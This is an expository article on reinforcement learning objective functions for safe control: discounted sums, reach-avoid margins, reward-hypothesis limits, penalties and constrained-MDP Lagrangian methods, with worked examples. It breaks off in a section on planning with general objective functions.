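# Objective functions in reinforcement learning beyond the discounted sum of rewards

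## The standard objective and a test problem with a target and a hazard

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy. Training changes the policy to raise an overall score, and the objective function is the rule that turns a sequence of rewards into that score. Most of the field uses the same objective function, which multiplies each reward by a factor that shrinks over time, adds up the results, and averages the total over random outcomes.

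A sum lets good steps offset bad ones. That works when the rewards are profits, but it is a poor fit for an aircraft that has to reach a stretch of airspace and never hit the ground, because no amount of good flying makes up for a crash.

Researchers have proposed many other objective functions, based for example on the largest reward along the way, the smallest reward, the spread of outcomes, or formulas of temporal logic (a formal language for conditions such as "eventually" and "never"). It is less clear which of them suit tasks like the aircraft's. *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations* (Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) introduces two objectives made for such tasks. It says in a single sentence that three more general proposals, by Wang and colleagues (2020), Cui and Yu (2023) and Tang and colleagues (2025), are "either not able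 to or are not tailored to" handle several rewards and penalties at once in safe control. These are different criticisms, and some formal tools are needed to tell which applies to each proposal.

### States, rewards and the discounted sum

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward R(s, a). The Markov assumption is that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, points out that this assumption loses no generality in principle, since one can always enlarge the state to include whatever part of the past matters. This is called state augmentation, and several alternatives to the sum of rewards depend on it. An MDP is deterministic if each action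 in a given state always has the same result.

An MDP does not yet settle how to weigh a reward now against a reward later. Hauskrecht (2000), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, describes the objective function as the part that combines the stepwise rewards, and names two versions in frequent use. One adds up the rewards over a fixed number of steps. The other runs forever and discounts, with a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

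G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

In both versions the agent maximises the expected total, which is the average over all possible random outcomes. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected total from state s onwards under the best policy. Q(s, a) is the expected total if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the best policy.

Murphy gives two reasons for discounting. It keeps the sum of rewards finite when the process never ends, provided the rewards are bounded, and it encourages the agent to collect rewards sooner. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. With γ = 0, the agent maximizes only its next reward. We can also interpret 1 − γ as the probability that the process ends at the next step, so with γ = 0.99 it lasts about 100 steps on average. A task with a known, finite number of steps doesn't need discounting, so γ can be 1.

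### The Bellman update

The discounted sum from now on equals the current reward plus γ times the discounted sum from the next step on. This small identity leads to the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of { R(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)] }

Here E is the average over the next states s′, weighted by their probabilities. (Economists often write β for γ, as in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).)

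In a two-step problem with γ = 0.9, the agent first chooses between actions a and b. Action a gives a reward of 3 and leads to state X, where the best action gives 1. Action b gives a reward of 2 and leads with equal probability to state Y, where the best action gives 4, or state Z, where the best action gives 1. The values are calculated backwards from the last step, where each state's value is its best reward, so V(X) = 1, V(Y) = 4 and V(Z) = 1. At the start, a has a value of 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.9, and b has a value of 2 + 0.9 × (½ × 4 + ½ × 1) = 4.25. The agent should take b, although a gives a larger immediate reward.

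When the process has no last step, the values can't be calculated backward from the end. Value iteration instead starts with any guess at the values, puts it into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, takes the result as the new guess, and repeats. Each repetition is called a Bellman update. The procedure converges because the update is a contraction, which means that it shrinks the gap between any two sets of value estimates by at least a fixed factor. If two estimates differ by at most d at every state, averaging over next states leaves them at most d apart, the discount reduces this bound to γd, adding the same reward to both doesn't change the gap, and choosing the best action for each can't widen it. By a theorem of Banach that Hauskrecht cites, repeated updates therefore approach the same answer from any first guess.

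Reducing the largest error below a tenth of its original size takes at most 22 updates with γ = 0.9, but can take 230 with γ = 0.99. Hauskrecht also gives a rule for when to stop. If two successive estimates differ by at most ε everywhere, the newer one lies within γε/(1 − γ) of the true values, which is 9ε for γ = 0.9. At γ = 1 the argument no longer guarantees convergence or bounds the error. That matters for objectives with no built-in discount, since Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, treat contraction as crucial for value iteration and related methods to converge.

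Value iteration requires the transition probabilities, which are often unknown, in which case the agent has to learn from experience. In Q-learning, the agent keeps a table of the values Q(s, a). After each step, it moves the entry for the state and action it just tried slightly towards the reward plus γ times the highest entry for the next state. This is the Bellman update with one sampled next state in place of the average over possible next states. Murphy reports that the table converges to the correct values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the adjustments shrink at a suitable rate.

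However, the size of the table grows exponentially with the number of variables. With ten cells per variable, six variables give a million states and twelve give a trillion. For larger problems, researchers replace the table with a neural network, but Murphy warns that updates of this sort may then diverge.

### What is special about sums

Replacing the plus sign in the Bellman equation with another operation works only sometimes, because the equation depends on two properties of addition that other operations may lack.

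The first is that the average of "this reward plus the rest" equals this reward plus the average of the rest. In the example, action b leads to a total of 2 + 3.6 = 5.6 or 2 + 0.9 = 2.9. The average of these is 4.25, which the update found without looking at whole sequences. Now suppose the objective is instead the largest single reward, with no discount. Action b then yields 4 if the coin falls one way and 2 if it falls the other, for an average of 3. An update that stores only the average for the next step compares the immediate reward of 2 with an expected 2.5 and returns 2.5 instead of 3. Sharpless and colleagues' theory covers deterministic systems, and they concede that guarantees for random ones need more work because expectation and extrema do not commute.

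The other property of the sum is that past rewards do not affect the best action. If an agent must choose between a sure reward of 3 and a coin toss between 4 and 0, it maximises the expected sum by taking the sure reward, because the toss averages 2 and past rewards add the same amount to both options. If the agent instead maximises the expected largest single reward, the best action depends on its largest reward so far. When that is 0, the sure reward is still better, by 3 to 2. When it is 3, the sure reward adds nothing, while the toss raises the expected largest reward to 3.5. The agent therefore needs to know its largest past reward, which the current state does not contain.

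This difficulty can arise without chance. Sharpless and colleagues describe an agent that stands between two targets and must visit both. A deterministic policy that depends only on the current position always turns the same way in the middle, so the agent reaches one target and never the other. To visit both, the agent has to remember where it has been. As Sharpless and colleagues stress, the rewards are Markovian, and the need for memory comes from the objective alone.

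### Margins and tasks

Hsu and colleagues distinguish safety, which means preventing bad events such as collisions, from liveness, which means eventually completing a goal. Either is fairly easy to achieve alone. For example, a robot can usually stay safe by never moving. Multi-objective safe control combines several such requirements, typically that the agent reach one or more targets and never enter a hazard.

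The literature disagrees on whether a sum of rewards can express this. Hauskrecht considers goal tasks easy to model, with a large reward for reaching the goal and little or nothing for other moves. Hsu and colleagues hold that cumulative rewards are unsuitable for encoding temporal-logic requirements. Hauskrecht's recipe works when there is only a goal: if only arrival is rewarded, the value is positive exactly where the agent has some chance of arriving. It can fail once there is also a hazard. With a reward of 10 for the goal and a penalty of 5 for the hazard, a robot that drives through the hazard to reach the goal still gets a total of 5. A large enough penalty would deter this robot, but someone has to choose its size.

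Reachability analysis, a branch of control theory, starts instead from two functions of the state. The target margin r is positive inside the target and zero or negative everywhere else. The safety margin q is positive outside the hazard and zero or negative inside it. Both are often signed distances, so q = 2 could mean that the agent is two metres from the nearest obstacle. If there are several obstacles, q is the smallest of their margins.

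Sign conventions differ between the papers. Hsu and colleagues use the opposite signs for both their "target margin" and their "safety margin", and their controller minimises. Sharpless and colleagues use the signs given here, except in one sentence where q is described as positive inside the hazard. That appears to be a slip, since their formulas require the opposite.

These margins can be used to score a whole trajectory. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) uses the convention that the score is positive if and only if the trajectory satisfies the task. It lists five canonical tasks. Two concern where the system is at a fixed final time, one with a constraint along the way and one without. The other three are to reach a target, to avoid a hazard, and to reach a target without entering the hazard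 first.

This last task, called reach-avoid, places no condition on what happens after arrival, which is sometimes appropriate. Hsu and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that should not enter an intersection until it reaches a spot where crossing traffic can see it. The car is then supposed to enter.

Reach-avoid is often the wrong objective because it requires safety only until the agent reaches the target. Reach-always-avoid requires the agent to reach the target at some time and never enter the hazard, before or after. Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert (2026) give a medical example in *Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions*. A drug enters the blood, passes to the kidneys and then leaves the body. The target is a sufficient total exposure in the blood over time, and the hazard is a toxic concentration in the kidneys. When the exposure reaches its threshold,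 some of the drug in the blood has yet to pass through the kidneys, so a dosing plan that is safe only up to that moment can poison the patient afterwards. Sharpless and colleagues saw the same problem in a small grid world, where agents trained for reach-avoid arrived safely at the target but could end up in places from which a collision was inevitable.

Reach-reach, the third task of interest, has two different targets and no hazard. The agent must reach both, in either order.

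### Four routes

A small problem shows how objectives differ on reach-always-avoid. An agent can take any of four routes from one starting state. The system is deterministic, each route has four steps, and the agent stays on the route it chooses. For each route, the table lists the margins of the four states after the start, in order; the start does not count.

| Route | Target margin r | Safety margin q | What happens |
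|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1, 3, 3, 3 | −1, 2, 2, 2 | Goes through the hazard, then reaches the target and stays |
| B | −1, 2, −1, −1 | 2, 2, 2, −1 | Reaches the target safely, leaves it and ends in the hazard |
| C | −1, −1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Reaches the target late and never enters the hazard |
| D | −1, −1, −1, −1 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | Never enters the hazard and never reaches the target |

Only C accomplishes the task. B would succeed if the task were reach-avoid, because it reaches the target before entering its one bad state. D is essentially the robot that never moves.

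The numbers were chosen to make C unattractive. A has the largest target margins and D the largest safety margins, while neither of C's margins ever exceeds 1. C also arrives a step later than A and B, so discounting puts it at a disadvantage. If an objective lets a large margin of one kind make up for failure of the other kind, it is liable to favour A or D.

The problem also shows why the target and the hazard can't be handled separately and the answers combined at the end. If route C is removed, an agent at the start can still reach the target by A or B, and can still avoid the hazard by D, but no remaining route does both. Hsu and colleagues point out that in reach-avoid problems generally, actions that reach the target and actions that avoid the hazard may both exist but be incompatible.

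### Five questions for any objective

The same five questions apply to the discounted sum and to every rival.

- Does the sign or size of its value show whether the task was accomplished? Ranking C first among the four routes is a weaker achievement. An agent that finds its best available route to be worth 7 still does not know whether that route is a success, unless some threshold separates success from failure.

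- Can it keep several signals apart? Suppose a designer adds the two margins and hands the agent r + q as its only reward. Every state on route D then pays 2, and so do the last two states on route C. The first group lies outside the target and the second inside it, and no objective that receives only the merged reward can recover the difference.

- Can the agent optimise it step by step? This asks for an update like Bellman's, for some reason to expect the update to converge, and for an account of how much of the past the state must carry. An objective that requires the full history at every step is computable in principle and hopeless in practice.

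- Does it remain correct when outcomes are random? Imagine an action that leads by a coin toss to route A or route D. The expected best target margin is (3 − 1)/2 = 1 and the expected worst safety margin is (−1 + 3)/2 = 1. Both are positive, yet the action fails however the coin falls. Reachability analysis traditionally treats disturbances as the moves of an opponent, which is a different matter from chance and can make the agent far too cautious. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, tabulate the main methods that combine reachability with learning. Seven of them learn without a model of the system, and five of those seven assume that it is deterministic.

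- Has anyone shown it to work beyond small tables? According to Ganai and colleagues, engineers have applied the classical grid-based form of reachability analysis in practice to systems with at most six dimensions, while one learned version in their table handles a state of 112 dimensions built from lidar readings. Convergence proofs for tables do not carry over to neural networks, so here the evidence has to come from experiments.

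## Keeping the sum: weighted rewards and limits on expected cost

Defenders of the sum can argue that a designer who dislikes the resulting behaviour should choose different rewards. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, generalised this view in the reward hypothesis, which states that whatever we mean by a goal or purpose can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. If the hypothesis is right, reach-always-avoid requires only a good reward function.

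### When a goal is a sum of rewards

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) work out which goals the hypothesis covers. They treat a goal as a preference over histories (finite sequences of observations and actions) and lotteries over histories. Their first four conditions come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice.

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
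- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: mixing X and Y with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, doesn't change which of them is better.
- Continuity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

A preference meets these four conditions if and only if there is a utility function, which gives each history a number so that the better lottery always has the higher average. This doesn't yet provide a usable reward, because the utility that a step adds may depend on everything that came before it. The fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, removes that dependence. It requires that putting the same transition t in front of two possible futures multiplies the difference in their utility by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, whatever the futures are. Bowling and colleagues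 prove that a preference meets all five conditions if and only if some reward r and discount γ satisfy

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

for every transition t and history h. This is the discounted sum again, except that the discount can differ between transitions. A discount of 1 everywhere gives the plain total, and a discount of 0 ends the scoring.

Reach-always-avoid fails the fifth condition if the designer wants to maximise the probability of accomplishing the task. A history then has utility 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. A future that stays safe without reaching the target and a future that ends in the hazard are both failures, so their utilities differ by 0. If a visit to the target is added before each, the first becomes a success and the second remains a failure, so their utilities differ by 1. Multiplying the original difference of 0 by any factor γ(t) cannot give 1.

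Adding one bit of memory to the state fixes this. The bit is a flag that is set when the agent first reaches the target, and the agent receives a reward of 1 at that moment. Scoring stops when the agent first enters the hazard, with a final reward of −1 if the flag is set and 0 if it is not. There is no other reward and no discounting. Routes A and D then total 0, B totals 1 − 1 = 0, and C totals 1. If outcomes are random, the expected total is the probability of success. Bowling and colleagues also suggest adding to the state for a goal that penalises variance.

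This is a strong case for the sum, but it has two weaknesses. Without discounting, the update is no longer guaranteed to be a contraction. The reward is also no lower for a crash than for a failure to arrive, so the agent prefers a 1% chance of success with a 99% chance of a crash to staying safely where it is.

A designer who says "never enter the hazard" presumably means something stricter, namely that C is better than D, D is better than A, and no chance of A is acceptable. This preference violates continuity, which requires some mixture of C and A to be exactly as good as D. Any mixture with a chance of A is worse than D, and the only mixture without one is C itself, which is better than D. No utility function can therefore represent the preference, and neither can a reward function.

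A defender of the hypothesis can reply that hardly anyone has such a preference, since airline passengers accept a small chance of a crash in order to reach their destination. That seems to describe people correctly, but it commits the designer to deciding how many arrivals outweigh one crash. The difficulty also disappears in a deterministic system, where the outcome of every action is certain.

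### What a constant discount leaves out

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying objectives by which rankings of policies each can produce. One is the standard discounted sum, with a reward that depends only on the latest transition and a constant discount below 1. Policies may be random but can depend only on the current state.

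A tiny change in a policy can only produce a tiny change in its expected discounted sum of rewards, but it can produce a large change in the probability of never entering a hazard. Consider a policy that steps into the hazard with a probability of 1 in 10,000 at each step, forever. It is certain to enter the hazard eventually, so its probability of success is 0, while a policy that never takes the step may succeed with probability 1. However, with γ = 0.99 and a penalty of 1 on entry, the expected discounted penalty is only about 0.01. Temporal logic can rank all policies with any such risk equally, below a perfectly safe one, which the discounted sum can't do.

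It also can't express a threshold, such as requiring a success probability of at least one half and treating all higher probabilities as equally good. It can't express every lexicographic ranking either, in which one quantity (say, safety) takes absolute priority and another only breaks ties. Subramani and colleagues show that some of these rankings can't be represented by assigning real numbers to policies, so changing the reward formula would not help.

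These results concern rankings of all policies, but a designer may care only about which policy comes first. Subramani and colleagues chose rankings because training often stops short of the best policy, and then the order of the others matters. They also found that a temporal-logic formula can't put three deterministic policies in strict order in a deterministic environment, as a sum of rewards can, because the formula is either true or false of each trajectory. They suspect that the most expressive of the 17 formalisms are not tractable to optimise in general.

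### Adding up the margins

The four routes provide a more concrete test. For each route, the table lists the undiscounted sum of its margins and the number of steps it spends in the target and in the hazard.

| Route | Sum of r | Sum of q | Steps in target | Steps in hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| B | −1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| D | −4 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The simplest way to combine two sums is linear scalarisation, which multiplies each by a non-negative weight and adds the results. With weight w on the target margin and 1 − w on the safety margin, A scores 5 + 3w, C scores 4 − 4w and D scores 12 − 16w. D scores highest when w is below 7/19 (about 0.37), and A scores highest above that. C never scores highest because A has a higher value on both sums.

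Linear scalarisation can miss good compromises. Of the pairs (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), no weights select the third, although neither of the others beats it on both counts. Multi-objective reinforcement learning methods can avoid this by computing the Pareto front, the set of options that no other option dominates. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every count and better on at least one. The front doesn't help here, because A dominates both B and C. Only A and D are on the front, so a method that keeps only the front discards the one route that accomplishes the task.

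The problem lies in the quantities being added. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) repeats an observation from earlier work that safety saturates, meaning that once a system is past the safety threshold, a bigger margin makes it no safer. Route C is already safe with a margin of 1 per step, and two thirds of D's total of 12 comes from margin above that level. In route A's total, large safety margins later on offset its one step in the hazard.

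### Rewarding events instead of margins

A supporter of the sum would say that the mistake was adding up the margins. Suppose instead that the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step in the target and a penalty of M for each step in the hazard. A then scores 3 − M, B scores 1 − M, C scores 2 and D scores 0, so C has the highest score when M exceeds 1.

A larger penalty also ensures that a positive value means success. With M = 2, route A fails but is still worth 1, and the agent would choose it if C were unavailable. When M is 3 or more, no failing route is worth more than 0.

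Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove in *Safe Value Functions* that this works in general for deterministic systems. They divide the states into those from which the agent can avoid failure forever and those from which failure is inevitable. If there is an upper limit on how long failure can take once it is inevitable, then every penalty above some finite size makes all optimal policies safe wherever safety is possible. These policies also earn as much reward as any safe policy can. The designer therefore doesn't have to find exactly the right M, and can in principle choose a very large one.

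### What the penalty costs

The first difficulty is that discounting shrinks distant penalties. At γ = 0.99, a penalty 500 steps away is multiplied by 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066, so a penalty of 100 counts for less than an immediate reward of 1.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) derives a sufficient penalty by comparing the most an unsafe action can earn with the least a safe one can. Suppose each reward lies between r_min and r_max, the agent pays C at every step forever once it has failed, and failure follows within H steps of an unsafe action, whatever the agent does in between. The unsafe action earns at most r_max for H steps and −C from then on. The safe action leads to a life that earns at least r_min per step. Writing out the two discounted sums and rearranging gives

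C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

The penalty required grows exponentially with the delay H. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a penalty of about 0.11 per step is enough when H = 10, but H = 500 requires about 151.

The penalty needed also depends on the other rewards. Massiani and colleagues calculated penalties for a simplified satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, with γ = 0.6. When the only reward is 1 for holding the correct position at rest, any positive penalty makes the value function safe. When the reward is 1 for being near the right altitude at any speed, the penalty has to be 111, because the satellite now collects rewards in states from which it can no longer avoid failure. A reward function that instead subtracts reward for high speed and thrust requires a penalty of 136. Designers often add such rewards to speed up learning, which can raise the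 penalty they need without their knowing by how much.

Massiani and colleagues warn that arbitrarily large penalties can lead to poor exploration and numerically ill-conditioned problems. They also leave open whether a finite penalty still ensures safety when a neural network represents the values, since changing the estimate for an unsafe state also changes the estimates for safe ones.

Random outcomes raise a further problem. If an action earns an extra reward of 10 and leads to the hazard with probability p, at a penalty of M, the agent takes it whenever pM is less than 10. With M = 1,000, it accepts any risk below 1%. To deter it from a one-in-a-million risk, M has to exceed ten million. If every available action carries some risk, no penalty produces a perfectly safe policy, and raising M only makes the agent give up more and more reward for smaller reductions in risk. (Other objectives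 deal with the spread of outcomes directly, and a later section covers them.)

All of this is consistent with rationality, because continuity requires such an exchange rate. But the designer has to state that rate in advance, usually without knowing which risks the agent will find.

### Putting a limit on the hazard

A constrained MDP has a cost separate from the reward, and the designer sets a limit on the cost instead of a weight. The agent maximises the expected sum of rewards while keeping the expected sum of costs at or below the limit d. If there are several hazards, each can have its own cost and limit.

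Let the reward be 1 for each step in the target and the cost be 1 for each step in the hazard. A cost budget of 0 permits only C and D, without anyone having to choose a penalty. The agent picks C because it earns 2 and D earns 0.

A zero budget rules out the hazard only because the cost is never negative, so no later step can cancel the cost of an earlier one. If the constraint instead required the safety margins to add up to at least 0, all four routes would satisfy it, and A would be the best route because it has the largest sum of target margins.

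A positive budget can allow the agent to go through the hazard often. With d = 0.5, the agent does best by tossing a fair coin between A and C, for an expected reward of 2.5 and an expected cost of 0.5, so half of all runs go through the hazard. This objective also violates independence. C is better than A, because A alone is over budget. But the order reverses if we mix each of them half and half with D, because the mixture with A has an expected reward of 1.5 and an expected cost of 0.5, which is within budget, while the mixture with C has an expected reward of only 1. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example, and another in which a constrained objective violates continuity. A single reward function therefore cannot reproduce constrained objectives in general.

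### Lagrangian training

Most algorithms for constrained MDPs nevertheless go back to a weighted sum, and adjust the weight during training. They use the Lagrangian

L = J_R − λ(J_C − d)

where J_R is the policy's expected total reward, J_C its expected total cost, and λ ≥ 0 the Lagrange multiplier, a penalty per unit of cost. The policy changes to increase L and the multiplier changes to decrease it. A typical version, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it, keeps two sets of value estimates, one for reward and one for cost. Training repeats four steps:

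1. Run the current policy and record its rewards and costs.
2. Update both sets of estimates. Each is an ordinary discounted sum, so each has an ordinary Bellman update.
3. Adjust the policy towards actions with a higher estimated reward minus λ times the estimated cost.
4. Replace λ by λ + η(J_C − d), or by 0 if that is negative. Here η is a small step size.

Suppose that on the test problem λ starts at 0, η is 0.4, the budget is zero, and the agent always follows the best policy for the current λ. The agent first picks A, which earns 3. A's cost of 1 raises λ to 0.4, and A is still best at 2.6. λ then rises to 0.8, where A is worth 2.2, and to 1.2, where A is worth 1.8 and the agent switches to C, which is worth 2. C has zero cost, so λ stays at 1.2. Training finds a large enough penalty by itself, but only after the agent has entered the hazard several times.

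With a budget of 0.5, the solution is to choose between A and C by a fair coin toss. The agent always prefers A when λ < 1 and C when λ > 1. At λ = 1, A and C tie, as does every mixture of them, so the right multiplier doesn't single out the fair coin toss. Massiani and colleagues make the same point with a two-action example. Strong duality holds there, meaning that the constrained problem and the best penalised problem have the same optimal value, yet some optimal policies of the penalised problem break the constraint.

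In practice λ tends to oscillate because its level reflects the total of past violations. It starts to fall as soon as the cost drops below the budget, but it can stay too high for a while after the policy has become safe enough, and too low for a while after the policy has become unsafe again. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related delay in methods whose penalty stays at zero until the average cost exceeds the budget, which may be too late if the cost estimates are out of date. One remedy for the oscillation is to adjust λ with a PID controller, a tool from engineering that responds to the current violation and its recent trend as well as to the accumulated total. Another is Constrained Policy Optimization, which is designed to make every update satisfy the constraint. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*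 (2025), it needs more computation because it solves a constrained subproblem at each step.

### Why a budget of zero is awkward

The theory behind Lagrangian training usually assumes Slater's condition, which says that some policy has an expected cost strictly below the limit. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) calls this condition mild in practice, since one usually knows of such a policy. The condition fails when the limit is zero, because costs can't be negative and even the safest possible policy only meets the limit exactly.

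This matters because the spare room, or slack, controls how large the multiplier may have to be. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022) includes the standard bound

λ* ≤ (reward of the best permitted policy − reward of the policy with slack) / slack

As the slack goes to zero, the bound stops being useful. Many algorithms need it, for instance to decide how large λ may get. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) keeps the multiplier within a range fixed beforehand and assumes Slater's condition to prove convergence. Guarantees on learning speed also weaken. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* (2024) notes that bounds on the reward lost during learning commonly contain a factor of one over the slack. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy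 Learning in CMDP* (2022) proves that, without Slater's condition, no method that learns from data collected by another policy can ensure zero violation in general.

The general guarantee is lost, but a solution may well still exist. In the test problem, any λ above 1 selects C, even though no policy has slack. Massiani and colleagues' theorem explains why, because it covers deterministic systems with a zero budget and doesn't rely on Slater's condition. In a finite MDP with random outcomes, some finite multiplier also works if a perfectly safe policy exists, since the constrained problem is a linear program. But that multiplier may be enormous, for the same reason that a one-in-a-million risk required a penalty of ten million. With a zero budget, the update can never lower λ, so a single overestimate of the cost makes the agent permanently more cautious.

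A small positive budget is the natural compromise, and it restores the slack if a perfectly safe policy exists. The probability of ever entering the hazard can't exceed the expected number of steps in it, so an undiscounted budget of 0.01 ensures at least a 99% chance of staying out. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that the converse is false. For example, a policy that enters the hazard in 1% of runs but stays for 50 steps each time has an expected cost of 0.5, so a budget of 0.01 would forbid it despite its 99% chance of staying out.

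### How well the constrained methods work

Lagrangian methods are common baselines in the experiments on reachability values in later sections, so it helps to know how reliable they are on the problems they were designed for. Spoor and colleagues compared three ways of setting the multiplier on eight standard simulated tasks, four in navigation and four in running under a speed limit. They tested a fixed λ, chosen after trying 25 values between 0.1 and 10, the gradient update from step 4 above, and a PID update. Each result averages ten training runs of 35 million steps. The table gives some of the results, with average reward before the slash and average cost after it.

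| Task and cost limit | Fixed λ | Gradient update | PID update |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, limit 10 | 5.8 / 8.5 | 6.6 / 9.1 | 22.3 / 27.5 |
| PointGoal1, limit 25 | 23.8 / 25.5 | 22.8 / 25.5 | 24.7 / 30.8 |
| PointCircle1, limit 25 | 45.2 / 4.8 | 41.8 / 19.9 | 46.1 / 23.4 |
| AntVelocity, limit 25 | −2602 / 0.5 | 3387 / 27.8 | 3332 / 18.6 |

On PointGoal1, where a simulated robot drives past hazards to a goal, no method met the limit of 25, although two came very close. At the limit of 10, the PID update earned far more reward than the others by letting the cost reach almost three times the limit. Across all eight tasks, with two limits each, the average cost was over the limit in 18 of 48 cases: 7 with the fixed multiplier, 4 with the gradient update and 7 with PID. Four of the 18 were over by less than one unit. No method was consistently best, even within a single task. The comparison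 is slightly unfair to PID because Spoor and colleagues tried only one setting of its gains and left out the term that responds to trends.

Individual runs can also break the limit when the average stays within it. Because Lagrangian methods do not strictly enforce constraints, Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than the one they want. Doing so could greatly reduce reward, judging by PointGoal1, where the gradient update earned about 70% less reward with a limit of 10 than with a limit of 25.

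Training was also fragile in other experiments. In *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026), a Lagrangian baseline on PointGoal1 needed a very low policy learning rate of 0.000005, and its reward fell to about zero at a rate of 0.0003. The cost estimates also drifted to around −800 until the experimenters set a lower limit, although the true values had to lie between 0 and 100. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that a multiplier update rule designed to damp the oscillations reduced safety violations by up to 74%.

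The cost limits in Spoor and colleagues' comparison ranged from 10 to 400, so even a method that met all of them could enter the hazard in every run. Other experiments set the limit to zero. *SHAPO* (2026) does this on two simulated walking tasks, where any cost breaks the constraint, and measures performance by the number of failures that accumulate over training.

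## Wang et al. (2020): planning for functions that ignore the order of rewards

Penalties and cost budgets change what the agent adds up, but the objective still relies on sums. In *Planning with General Objective Functions*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2020) replace the sum with other functions of the rewards. They show that a planner can efficiently find a near-optimal policy for a large class of functions that ignore the order in which the rewards arrive.

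Wang et al. give four examples of such functions. The minimum suits a self-driving car if a crash gives a reward of −1 and everything else gives 0. The maximum has uses in finance, and Cui and Yu later handled it by changing the Bellman update. The median is less sensitive than the average to a few false readings from a noisy sensor. The sum of the K largest rewards suits an agent that has room for only K of them.

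### The setting

The system is deterministic and finite, and the planner has a table listing the reward and next state for every state-action pair. Each episode starts in a fixed state and has a horizon of H steps. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, and an objective function f turns the list of H rewards into a score between 0 and 1. The planner must find a policy whose score is within ε of the best possible. It can query f for the score of any list of rewards, so it doesn't need a formula for f. A planner is "efficient" if its running time doesn't grow exponentially with H.

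A policy may depend on the current state and the step number. Since nothing is random, choosing a policy means choosing a list of H actions. Using the step number removes one of the difficulties with memory. The agent between two targets can turn left at step 1 and right when it passes the middle again at step 5, although its position is the same.

Wang and colleagues remark that planning and learning are almost equivalent in such a system, because an agent can visit every state, try every action and record the results. This works in a simulator, but a real vehicle would have to drive into each hazard once to learn its effects.

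### Three conditions on the objective

A function is symmetric if rearranging the rewards never changes the score. The minimum is symmetric, but the discounted sum is not. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 followed by 0 scores 1, while 0 followed by 1 scores 0.9.

Approximate homogeneity means that small percentage changes in the rewards cause only small changes in the score. More exactly, multiplying each reward by a factor between 1 and 1 + δ (the factor can differ between rewards) changes the score by at most some tolerance τ. The maximum qualifies, since raising every reward by up to 1% raises the maximum by at most 0.01. A function f that is 1 when every reward is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise does not qualify, because raising a single reward from 0.499 to 0.501 can move the score from 0 to 1.

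Insensitivity to small entries means that replacing every reward below a cutoff c with 0 changes the score by at most τ. The maximum meets this condition too, because it changes by less than c. A function that is 1 when every reward is positive and 0 otherwise does not, because the rewards 1 and 0.001 score 1, but the score drops to 0 if 0.001 is replaced with 0. It meets the other two conditions, since multiplying a positive reward by a positive factor can't turn it into 0.

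Two large families of functions meet all three conditions. The first is the symmetric norms, which measure the length of a vector and ignore the order and signs of its entries. The maximum and the average are symmetric norms when rewards can't be negative. The second is the symmetric functions with a Lipschitz constant L, which means that changing every reward by at most d changes the score by at most Ld. The minimum, the median and the k-th largest reward all have L = 1.

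### Counting rewards above a threshold

Wang and colleagues begin with the k-th largest reward. A Bellman update can't maximise it directly, but a planner can ask a simpler question: is there a policy that collects at least k rewards of size l or more? To answer it, the planner maximises the number of such rewards, working backwards from the last step:

V_h(s, l) = max over a of { [r(s, a) ≥ l] + V_{h+1}(s′, l) }

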